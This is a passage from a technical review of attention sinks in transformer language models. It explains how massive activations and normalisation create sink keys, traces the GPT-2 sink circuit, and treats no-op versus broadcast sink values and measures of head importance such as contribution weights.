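For tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged in the decisive blocks. Each entry of the output is then a weighted sum of products of two input entries, in other words a quadratic function of the input. For a few output entries, this function is very large and depends almost entirely on one direction, the unit vector $s$:

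$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\, (s \cdot x)^2$$

The factor $\lambda_k$ differs between entries, but $s$ is nearly the same for all of them. An input that points along $s$ therefore activates all these entries together, in nearly fixed proportions, which matches how massive activations behave.

Squaring makes the block highly selective. The vectors in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 entries, and normalisation gives them a length of about 64. A vector in a random direction typically has a component of about 1 along $s$, which squares to about 1. A vector whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 has a component of 32, which squares to 1,024. A moderate difference in direction becomes a thousandfold difference in output, and $\lambda_k$ scales the output up further.

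The amplification takes place in one or two early blocks. Later blocks change the affected entries by amounts that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the large values remain in the residual stream until blocks near the end add values of the opposite sign:

| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear in layer | They disappear in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
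| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Sun and colleagues tested whether the first token's meaning matters by placing every token of the vocabulary in the first position in turn. Depending on the model, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Most of the exceptions in the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

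Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations in the middle of a text. According to Sun and colleagues, the embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the normalisation's learned scale factors, which makes them unusually long after normalisation. Early heads at these positions then attend mostly to the token itself. The token therefore resembles a first token, and the same amplifier acts on it.

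### From massive activations to a matching key

Each block normalises its input first, so massive activations do not directly produce high attention scores. RMSNorm, the method used in Llama, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries. In an invented example, a vector has 4,096 entries, of which two are 2,000 and −1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. Its length is about 2,237, so normalisation multiplies every entry by about 0.029. The two large entries become about 57 and −29, and the others shrink to about 0.03 or −0.03. An ordinary vector, with only 1s and −1s, would be unchanged.

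Normalisation thus removes nearly everything that distinguishes one such token from another, leaving a few large entries in nearly fixed proportions. Sun and colleagues compared tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B and found that their vectors pointed in varied directions before the amplifying block and in almost the same direction after it. Peng and colleagues observed the same convergence across texts in Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, and found it complete after two layers.

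A head computes the sink's key from this near-constant vector:

$$k_{\text{sink}} = W_K\, x_{\text{sink}} \approx \sum_{c \in C} x_{\text{sink},c}\, W_K e_c$$

$C$ is the small set of entries with massive activations, and $W_K e_c$ is the column of the key matrix that belongs to entry $c$. The sink's key depends only on these few columns, so it barely changes from text to text. Sun and colleagues found that sink keys usually occupy only one or two of the 128 available dimensions. During training, a head can therefore adjust its queries to a nearly constant key.

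The score of a key is its length times the length of the query times the cosine of the angle between them. A short key can therefore score higher than a long one if its direction is closer to the query's. With a query of length 10, a key of length 2 at cosine 0.8 scores 16, while a key of length 8 at cosine 0.1 scores 8. Sun and colleagues compared a typical sink head with a head that has no sink. In the sink head, the queries lay closer to the sink's key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, while in the other head they were about equally far from both. They show this with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions but distorts distances, so the plots illustrate the explanation without measuring the effect.

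The sink's value vector is computed from the same near-constant input, so within a given head it is also nearly the same for every text. Its length depends on what the head's value matrix does to the few large entries in that input. Training can make this length close to zero in one head and sizeable in another.

If normalisation turns massive activations into a constant vector, making them even larger should have little effect on sinks. Training runs by Sun and colleagues bear this out. Without weight decay, the largest activation in their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent. In other runs, they replaced the feed-forward blocks or changed the normalisation:

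| Model design | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Older feed-forward block (GeLU) | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks only | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Each entry squashed separately instead of normalised | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

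Sinks formed in all of these models, even those with comparatively small activations. Similarly, when Kiya and colleagues moved the BOS token in Mistral, an existing model, the token began to attract attention one or more layers before it developed massive activations. Sinks therefore form through the amplifier in standard Llama-style training, but a model without the amplifier gives one token a distinctive key in another way.

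Peng and colleagues built such an alternative by hand. They reserved a small set of residual stream entries for the first token, setting those entries to zero at all other positions and setting the first token's remaining entries to zero. This gives the first token a distinctive and nearly content-free vector without amplification. In models with about a billion parameters, the share of sink heads rose from 33–68 percent to 71–76 percent, depending on the learning rate.

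### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 differs from Llama in two respects that matter here. It adds a learned vector $p_j$ for each position to the token's embedding, and each head adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to its queries. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter version to both. Writing out the score that a query at position $i$ gives to the key at position $j$, apart from a constant factor, gives

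$$(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j) + \text{terms that do not depend on } j$$

The terms that don't depend on $j$ cancel in the softmax. The term with the query bias depends on $j$ but not on $i$, so it shifts a given token's score by the same amount for every query. In most heads in the deeper layers, this term is far larger for the first token than for any other.

The first feed-forward block causes much of the difference. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective position encoding as the position vector plus the block's output for it, $\text{FF}_1(p_j) + p_j$. For the first position, three of the encoding's 768 entries are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The key matrices and query biases of later heads combine to give those same entries the largest weights. The key computed from the first position's encoding therefore points in the direction of the query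 bias, while those computed from the other positions' encodings tend to point away from it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens, from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the average attention from the second half of each text to the first token in layers 4 to 11:

| Intervention | Attention to the first token | Share of normal |
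|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme entries | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| *Control:* swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
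| *Control:* zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| *Control:* zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 100.0% |

In the controls, removing the token's embedding changes almost nothing, so the sink does not depend on the token's identity. Both swaps take place in the output of the first feed-forward block, but only swapping the effective encodings removes the sink, so later layers respond to the transformed position signal rather than the raw one. Skipping every feed-forward block disrupts the whole model, so the result is weak evidence about the first block in particular.

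When GPT-2's first token is given the second position's vector, it still attends only to itself, so its values are as unmixed as before. Yet it receives an average of only 0.017 of the attention, compared with about 0.034 if attention were spread evenly. An unmixed value is enough to produce a sink in several RoPE models, including Llama, but GPT-2 also needs the right position vector.

The account is incomplete, since nearly half of the sink's attention remains when there is no query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute. They studied a single small model, and only after training, so they can't say how the circuit develops.

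None of the three components is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite studies that found sinks in models without query biases, without feed-forward blocks and without position encodings. Sun and colleagues' attention-only model, which has no feed-forward blocks, also had a sink ratio of 73.9 percent. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that models learn to form sinks with whatever components their architecture has, as one would expect if sinks are useful to the model. Disabling a component that creates the sink in GPT-2 may therefore have no effect on the sink in another model.

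### Tracing the signals that direct a head to the sink

These studies start from a suspected mechanism and test it. One can also start from a single head that attends to the sink and work backwards to the components responsible. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed a method that does this with one run of the model on one prompt. They explain it in a poster on the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*

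The method first measures how far a head's score for one token, before the softmax, exceeds its average score for the other tokens. In the invented head from the first section, the scores were 5 for BOS and 1, 2 and 1 for the three words, so the difference for BOS is 5 − 4/3, or about 3.7. Unlike a softmax weight, this difference is linear in the scores, so it can be split into contributions that add up to the total.

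The next step splits each score by direction. A singular value decomposition of the product of the query and key matrices, $W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_m \sigma_m u_m v_m^\top$, turns the score for the query token $x_i$ and the attended token $x_j$ into a sum:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_m \sigma_m\, (x_i \cdot u_m)(v_m \cdot x_j)$$

*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had already used this basis to trace communication between heads in GPT-2. Usually only a few terms are large, and Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of directions that accounts for the whole preference. Since the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, they then calculate how much each component contributed in those directions, and keep the smallest set of components that accounts for the total. This gives a list of the heads and feed-forward blocks that caused the attention.

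Franco and Crovella applied the method to sinks and found what they call control signals. They analysed prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2, the signals responsible for the sink are in the attended token. This agrees with the circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues found, in which the query bias gives the first token the same advantage for every query. In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the signals are in the tokens that attend to the sink, so earlier components can influence whether a head attends to the sink by changing the query. The evidence comes from one type of prompt, and this difference between the models may not extend to other tasks.

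Methods that rely only on a model's vocabulary can miss these signals. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) splits the residual stream into bands by how strongly each direction is tied to the embedding and unembedding matrices, and finds that sinks depend on the band with the weakest ties. A vector in that band has little direct effect on the logits, so direct logit attribution can give almost no credit to a component that writes there, even if the attention of many later heads depends on its output.

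### Few components, many dependent heads

A few components create a sink that many heads use. When Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token to attend to itself in only the first three layers, they got 90 to 93 percent of the effect of forcing it in every layer. Doing the same in three middle or three late layers had almost no effect. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the output of one feed-forward block at two positions, which reduced average attention to the first token by 94 percent across the 96 heads of layers 4 to 11.

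Removing one of these early components changes the attention weights of a large share of the model's heads on almost any text, which can make the component look important for whichever behaviour a researcher is testing. The heads that attend to a sink are also not independent of one another, since anything that disturbs the sink affects them all.

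## What a head writes when it attends to the sink

A head's output is the sum of one part from the sink and one part from the rest of the text. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, putting more weight on the sink mainly shrinks the part from the rest of the text. If the value vector is sizeable, the sink also adds a nearly constant vector to the output. In language models, the evidence for near-zero sink values is stronger than for sizeable ones.

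### The sink part and the content part

For a single query, let $a$ be the sink weight and $s$ the sink value. The other tokens share the remaining weight, $1 - a$. Dividing each of their weights by $1 - a$ makes them sum to one again, and averaging their values with these renormalised weights gives a vector $c$. The head's average of all values is then

$$r = a\,s + (1 - a)\,c$$

The sink part is $a\,s$ and the content part is $(1-a)\,c$. The equation is exact and follows from the definition of attention. The vector $c$ is what the head would produce if the sink were unavailable and all other scores stayed the same.

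In the invented head from the first section, $a$ is 0.92, $s$ is (0.1, 0) and $c$ is (0.42, 2.52). The sink part is therefore (0.092, 0) and the content part (0.034, 0.200).

The output matrix acts on each part separately, so the head adds $a\,W_O s + (1-a)\,W_O c$ to the residual stream. This matrix can shrink some directions much more than others, so the length of $W_O s$ is a better guide to the sink's effect than the length of $s$. For this reason, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) measures value vectors after applying the output matrix.

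When a text starts with a BOS token, $s$ is a fixed vector for each head, because BOS attends only to itself. The sink part can therefore carry information about the text only through the single number $a$. If $a$ falls from 0.95 to 0.20, for example, the sink part shrinks from $0.95\,s$ to $0.20\,s$, and later layers could respond to the difference.

Without a BOS token, $s$ depends on the first token, but it varies little because of massive activations. If a text has several sinks, such as the BOS token and a full stop, $a$ is their combined weight and $s$ is the weighted average of their values.

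### Sink weight as a gate

When the sink value is close to zero, the sink part almost vanishes and the output is approximately $(1-a)\,c$. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, call $1-a$ an implicit gate and show that it is a sigmoid. Let $z_1$ be the sink's score and $z_2, z_3, \dots$ the scores of the other tokens, all after division by $\sqrt{d}$. The definition of the softmax gives

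$$1 - a = \frac{\sum_{j \ge 2} e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the sum over the other tokens turns this into

$$1 - a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L - z_1)}} = \text{sigmoid}(L - z_1), \qquad L = \log \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{z_j}$$

The quantity $L$ is a smoothed maximum of the text tokens' scores. In the toy example, $L$ is 2.55 and the sink's score $z_1$ is 5, so the gate is sigmoid(−2.45), or 0.08. The gate's value increases when a text token's score rises or the sink's score falls, and it is 0.5 when $L$ equals $z_1$.

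The "MoE" in the title stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a router sets how much each of several sub-networks contributes. Fu and colleagues compare a layer's heads to the experts and the heads' gates to the router. Some recent models have an explicit learned gate on each head, which also uses a sigmoid.

If $n$ tokens all have the score $z$, then $L = z + \log n$, so the gate opens as a text gets longer. For example, if the sink's score before the softmax is 5 and the other tokens each score 1, the gate is about 0.05 with three other tokens and about 0.95 with a thousand. Real scores vary and a model can learn to compensate, but a head that is idle on test prompts of a dozen words may be active on a long document. Barbero and colleagues also note that the sharp attention patterns they describe must eventually disperse as the context grows.

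The gate describes a head well only if the sink's value vector is small. Fu and colleagues compared the lengths of value vectors in several models with standard attention and found that the first token's was close to zero relative to those of later tokens. Guo and colleagues measured value vectors in every layer and head of Llama-3.1-8B on one short prompt and found that the BOS token's was on average much shorter than the others.

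*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) attributes the small values to the sink's vector lying close to the null space of the value matrix, the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Since the sink's vector has only a few large entries, training can bring this about by adjusting the few columns of the value matrix that multiply those entries.

### Heads that are active on some texts and idle on others

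Guo and colleagues call a head active at a token when it adds substantially to the residual stream there, and dormant when it adds little. They studied how heads switch between these states in an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy, which has a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each sequence begins with a BOS token. After most tokens, the task draws the next one at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current token and come from character pairs in Shakespeare. Three frequent tokens ("t", "e" and the space) act as triggers. After a trigger, the next token repeats the one just before the trigger, so "h" follows "ht".

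In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learns to predict the ordinary tokens and the head learns to copy. At a trigger token, the head attends to the preceding token. Elsewhere, it attends mostly to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector in the sequence. When Guo and colleagues set the attention output to zero, copying became worse than random guessing, but the predictions of ordinary tokens did not get worse.

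They then found a clear case of the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B, in head 25 of layer 16, counting both from zero. The head attends mostly to the sink on prose from Wikipedia, but on code from GitHub it attends to tokens in the text. Setting its values to zero raised the model's loss considerably on the code and hardly changed it on the prose. Ran-Milo cites this head as a real example of a trigger-dependent sink. A researcher who tested it only on prose would conclude that the model can do without it.

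Guo and colleagues chose this head because its condition is easy to describe. They report that many other heads also depend on context, some with less obvious conditions. The experiment set all of the head's values to zero, which removes both the sink part and the content part. On code, the head puts little weight on the sink, so losing the content part probably explains most of the damage there.

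The apostrophe head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, described earlier, changes state from one token to the next. Barbero and colleagues plotted the lengths of its value vectors on one prompt. The BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head writes very little by default and a lot when its condition holds. They compare the head to an if-else statement, call its default state an approximate no-op, and regard the head as a counterpart in a real model of the Bigram-Backcopy task.

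### How training shrinks the sink value

Guo and colleagues explain the small values of sink tokens by two tendencies that reinforce each other during training. When a head has nothing useful to add, training shifts its attention towards a token whose value does little harm. As that token receives more attention, training more strongly reduces any harm its value still does.

They proved each half of this argument for a simplified model of the Bigram-Backcopy task, in which the feed-forward block already predicts ordinary tokens perfectly. If the sink value is fixed and harmless, the sink's score grows roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ with training time $t$. If the sink's score is fixed and large, the sink value approaches a vector whose entries are nearly equal. The model adds these entries to the logits of the 64 tokens, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged,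 so the vector is harmless even though it isn't zero. If the sink value starts out random, its length shrinks to about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or an eighth, of the original.

The exact solution is more specific. Apart from such a constant, the best sink value in the simplified model is

$$s = -\frac{1-a}{a}\,c$$

With this value, the sink part cancels the content part. At a sink weight of 0.95, $s$ is only about a nineteenth as long as $c$. The cancellation assumes that $c$ is the same at every position. In real text $c$ varies, so a fixed sink value could cancel at most its average. As Guo and colleagues point out, the solution exists for any sink weight, so it does not by itself explain why trained models end up with large sink weights.

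They tested the account in OLMo-7B, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. In layer 24, the average attention to the sinks on a short prompt rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sinks' values shrank well below those of the other tokens, while their advantage in score grew roughly logarithmically. These results match the predicted pattern, but they come from one layer and one prompt.

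Guo and colleagues also appended 128 different tokens to the prompt, one at a time, and recorded the scores each gave to the earlier tokens. The scores for the sinks varied much less than those for ordinary tokens. In the formula for the gate, $z_1$ would then be almost constant, and $L$ would account for most of the variation. A head in this layer would become active mainly because some token in the text has a high score, rather than because the sink's score is lower than usual.

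Sink values need not be small, however. When Guo and colleagues made the feed-forward block trainable in one variant of the simplified model, the sink value settled at a non-negligible constant vector. This is likely because the feed-forward block can learn to compensate for a constant, so a head could write a sizeable vector at most positions without harming the predictions.

### No-op and broadcast

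*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes two mechanisms. In a no-op, a head attends to a sink with a near-zero value vector and writes almost nothing. In a broadcast, it attends to a sink with a sizeable value vector and writes nearly the same vector at many positions.

A bound on the sink value makes the first definition precise. Suppose that, for some set of queries, a head's sink weight is at least $1-\epsilon$ and the length of its output is at most $\delta$. Let $V$ be the length of the longest value vector. Then

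$$\lVert s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

To prove this, we rearrange the decomposition as $a\,s = r - (1-a)\,c$, where the right-hand side has length at most $\delta + \epsilon V$. Dividing by $a$, which is at least $1-\epsilon$, gives the result. With $V = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the sink value has length at most 0.16. A head that attends almost entirely to a sink and writes almost nothing must have a small sink value, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large one.

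The bound is too loose to be useful for weaker sinks. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the same $\delta$, it allows a length of 1.2, which is longer than any value vector in the head. Many heads that pass the 0.3 threshold of Gu and colleagues fall into this range. A small sink value doesn't guarantee a small output, since the content part may be large. In the toy example, the content part is about twice as long as the sink part.

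A broadcast has a different signature, which appears when one compares the head's outputs at all positions. Stack these outputs as the rows of a matrix $R$, and let $\mathbf{a}$ be the column of sink weights. The decomposition becomes

$$R = \mathbf{a}\, s^\top + E$$

Each row of $E$ is the content part at one position and has length at most $\epsilon V$. Every row of $\mathbf{a}\,s^\top$ is a multiple of the same vector $s$, so this matrix has rank one. If the sink weights are close to one and $s$ is sizeable, $R$ is also close to a rank-one matrix.

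The stable rank measures how close. It is the sum of the squared singular values of $R$ divided by the largest of them:

$$\text{sr}(R) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A rank-one matrix has a stable rank of 1. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, while three equal values give 3.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* combines the stable rank with the value-norm ratio, the comparison of value lengths described in the first section. It classifies sinks with a ratio of at most 0.2 as no-op-like and those with a ratio of at least 0.5 as broadcast-like, then uses the stable rank to check that broadcast-like heads write a shared vector. The stable rank cannot replace the ratio, because even a very short sink value can dominate a head's output if the content part is shorter.

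This can happen below the no-op cutoff. If the sink weight is 0.95 and the sink value is one fifth as long as $c$, the sink part has a length of 0.19 and the content part 0.05, in units of the length of $c$. The head writes much less than it would with its gate open, but the sink part makes up nearly four fifths of the two parts' combined length. The content part is longer only if the sink value is shorter than about a nineteenth of $c$. "No-op" thus describes how small the update is, and removing the head's output may still remove mostly a constant.

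The cutoffs also leave some sinks unclassified. An image model trained for the paper had 0.45 sinks per image, of which 0.25 were no-op-like and 0.09 broadcast-like, so about a quarter fell between the two types. These counts depend heavily on the definition of a sink. The researchers required 90 percent of queries to place at least half of their attention on the same token. When they required this of every query, only 0.02 sinks of each type remained per image.

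Broadcasting differs from over-mixing because adding exactly the same vector at every position leaves the differences between positions unchanged. If the sink weights at two positions are $a_i$ and $a_j$, the sink part changes the difference between those positions by $(a_i - a_j)\,s$, which is small when both weights are close to one.

### Changing the sink's value or the attention to it

Value lengths and ranks describe a head's output but don't show whether later layers depend on it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* therefore adds two kinds of intervention. Some replace the sink's value and leave the attention weights unchanged. Another removes attention to the sink and increases the other weights so that they sum to one.

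The first tests used small models trained on a known task. In the no-op task, a single attention head must leave some tokens unchanged and cancel others. The trained head gave 99.3 percent of its attention to a dedicated first token when it had to write nothing, and 1.2 percent when it had to cancel a token. After multiplication by the output matrix, the first token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as those of ordinary tokens. Setting it to zero made no practical difference. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value raised the error from 0.02 to 0.50, which confirms that the attention would have transmitted a large value if there had been one.

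In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must pick out one token, whose position varies between inputs, and add a transformed copy of it at every position. Both layers developed a sink on the selected token, and zeroing its value was very damaging in either layer, but more so in the first. Replacing the second-layer value with that of the selected token from another input made the model broadcast the other input's content. The same replacement in the first layer hardly changed what the model broadcast. A value can evidently be indispensable without carrying the content that the model broadcasts, so zeroing alone cannot show whether a value carries that content.

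They applied the same interventions to pretrained vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their main example is DINOv2, an image model from Meta. In its largest version, sinks with suppressed values are concentrated in the early and middle layers, and sinks with ordinary value lengths and a stable rank near one in the deeper layers. Both types also occur in a version with registers, which are extra tokens without image content. The outcome of each intervention was the change in the final vectors of the image patches:

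| Intervention | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary value |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

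The decomposition explains why a model still works when a no-op sink's value is zeroed, but not when attention to the sink is removed. Since $s$ is already close to zero, zeroing it changes almost nothing. Removing attention to the sink sets $a$ to zero, so the content part is no longer scaled down and the output changes from $(1-a)\,c$ to $c$. At a sink weight of 0.95, this multiplies the content part by 20.

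In the tested heads with broadcast-like sinks, a sink value from another image worked nearly as well as the original, so most of the shared vector is the same for every image. These heads therefore seem to broadcast a fixed bias rather than a summary of the particular image. The experiment measured changes in the patch vectors, so it doesn't show how much each type of sink matters for recognising what an image contains.

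### Evidence from language models

The vision results do not transfer directly to language models. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can collect information from the whole image before other tokens attend to it. In a causal model, the BOS token cannot attend to later tokens, so a head that broadcasts its value can only add a fixed vector, scaled by the sink weight. The BOS token therefore cannot carry a different message for each input, as the sink does in the artificial task, although a sink later in a text could in principle do so.

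Some work on language models describes the sink part as a fixed bias. Su and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Massive Activations*, split the attention output in the same way and found the sink part nearly identical across positions and inputs. *Massive Activations* also found that the sinks on ordinary tokens disappeared when GPT-2 was trained with an additional learned key and value in each head. Su and colleagues conclude that a sink is an implicit bias.

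Both findings are also compatible with a no-op. If the sink part were close to zero, it would be nearly identical everywhere too, and a learned key with a small value would give a head somewhere to put unneeded attention. Distinguishing a bias from a no-op requires measuring the vector's length as well as how much it varies.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to sinks to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. It takes value length into account by calling a sink "computationally active" if its value is large enough to influence the model, and argues that only some sinks are. Its results suggest that the sink scores useful for detection come mainly from sinks with larger values. This is indirect evidence for sizeable sink values, since a signal can help a detector without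 having caused the hallucination.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a more direct manipulation, in language models that also process non-text inputs such as images and sound. It describes the sink part as a bias shared by all tokens. The researchers rotated each head's output towards the sink value without changing its length, and performance improved. But the rotation also moved attention away from the sinks and towards the non-text tokens. The improvement may come from that shift, so it is weak evidence that the shared vector itself is useful.

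Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that setting the first token's value to zero in language models caused a negligible loss of performance. This corresponds to the first intervention in the table, and the result is what no-op sinks would produce. If many heads in these models broadcast a large vector that later layers needed, the loss should have been noticeable. A few heads' sink values could still matter for a narrow behaviour without noticeably affecting overall performance.

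Running a causal model on the BOS token alone gives the sink value $W_O s$ for every head at once, because the BOS token's vector does not depend on the tokens after it. A sample of normal text is then enough to compare its length with those of the corresponding vectors for ordinary tokens in the same head.

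## Whether attention to the sink predicts a head's importance

A head's sink score is a weak guide to its importance. Researchers can often remove many of the highest-scoring heads with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but doing so can badly damage other abilities. A few sink heads also seem to be individually important. The length of a head's output vector is usually a better guide. A heavily attended token isn't necessarily important to a head's output either, since its value vector may be short or point against the rest of the output.

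### Scores that take value vectors into account

Attention weights overstate the influence of a token whose value vector is short. Norm-weighted attention, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, $A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$. But it ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both get high scores.

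Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account as well. Their measure is the share of the output $o_i$ that comes from the token at position $j$:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (A_{ij} W_O v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = A_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert W_O v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, W_O v_j)$$

The contribution weights of one query sum to 1, as attention weights do, but a token whose vector points against the output has a negative weight. The measures give very different results for the invented head from the first section, if its output matrix leaves vectors unchanged:

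| Token | Attention weight | Share of norm-weighted attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| The | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| sat | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

"Cat" accounts for two thirds of the output. If the BOS token had the value (3, 0) and the same attention weight, its contribution weight would be 0.98.

A head's contribution weights sum to 1 even if the head writes almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define a second version that replaces $o_i$ in the formula with the summed output of all heads in the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 70.8 percent of the attention on average but contributes only 14.2 percent of a layer's attention output. The paper gives the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one of the entries may be a copying error. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the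 figures are 63.2 and 24.3 percent.

They also tested how well the factors in the formula predict contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention alone explains 45 percent of the variance, and attention multiplied by the cosine explains 83 percent. For the first token, attention alone explains only 8 percent, and attention multiplied by value length explains 16 percent, but value length multiplied by the cosine explains 73 percent. A high sink weight is therefore poor evidence that the sink contributes much to the output.

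The strongest test of such a measure is to remove the tokens it ranks highest. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the rise in perplexity. If a measure is good, removing its highest-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing its lowest-ranked tokens should raise it only a little. Contribution weights did best, followed by norm-weighted attention and then raw attention.

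The main test left sink tokens untouched. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone included sinks in each measure's removal order, sinks came early in the attention-based order, and removing them made the models collapse. The researchers regard this as an error in the attention ranking, but by the logic of their test, a token is important if removing it ruins the model. The collapse may have come from losing the sink altogether, because they zeroed values in every layer, including the earliest, where the first token's own value vector feeds the feed-forward block that turns that token into a sink.

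### Whether sinks suppress information

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also argue that sinks actively suppress information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with other tokens' value vectors, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Many small attention weights on ordinary tokens could therefore add up to an unwanted contribution in their shared direction, which the sink's value vector would counteract.

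Squaring the decomposition from the previous section shows how this affects the length of the output. With $a$ as the sink weight, $s$ as the sink value and $c$ as the renormalised average of the other values, all after the output matrix,

$$\lVert o \rVert^2 = a^2 \lVert s \rVert^2 + 2a(1-a)\, s \cdot c + (1-a)^2 \lVert c \rVert^2$$

If $s \cdot c$ is negative, the head's output is shortest at a sink weight below 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this in real heads and take it as evidence against the view that a head's output simply shrinks as the head attends more to the sink.

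Suppose, for example, that ordinary value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, and that attention is spread over many of them, so that $c$ has a length of about 0.45. The sink value has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each ordinary value. The output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.75, where its length is 0.14, and its length rises to 0.2 at a sink weight of 1. If the sink value were exactly zero, making the sink a pure no-op, the lengths at these two weights would be 0.11 and 0. At any sink weight above two thirds, the opposing sink value makes the output longer than a zero value would.

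The opposing value cancels the push in the shared direction. In the example, the push is completely cancelled at a sink weight of about 0.83, but the part of the sink value at right angles to that direction remains. This is close to the solution Guo and colleagues derived for their simplified model, in which the sink part cancels an average of the other values.

The evidence that real models depend on this cancellation is limited. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show that when they set the sink value to zero, the weakest head outputs turn towards the shared direction of the other values. That follows from the equation, since without the sink part the output is an average of those values. As they scaled down the sink value in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. This suggests that the model uses the sink part, but perplexity would also rise if later layers had adapted to a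 constant vector that cancels nothing. Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value to zero, but found a negligible loss of performance.

### Twelve scores for inactive heads

If a head with a high sink score is inactive, a model should perform about as well without it. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared this criterion with others on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used six scores:

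| Score | A head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | the first token receives much of its attention |
| Average entropy | its attention is concentrated on a few tokens |
| First value length | the first token's value vector is short |
| Average value length | its value vectors are short on average |
| Last output length | its output at the last position is short |
| Average output length | its outputs are short on average |

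Each score also has a version divided by the average for all heads in the same layer, making twelve scores in total. The first score in the table is the sink score of Gu and colleagues.

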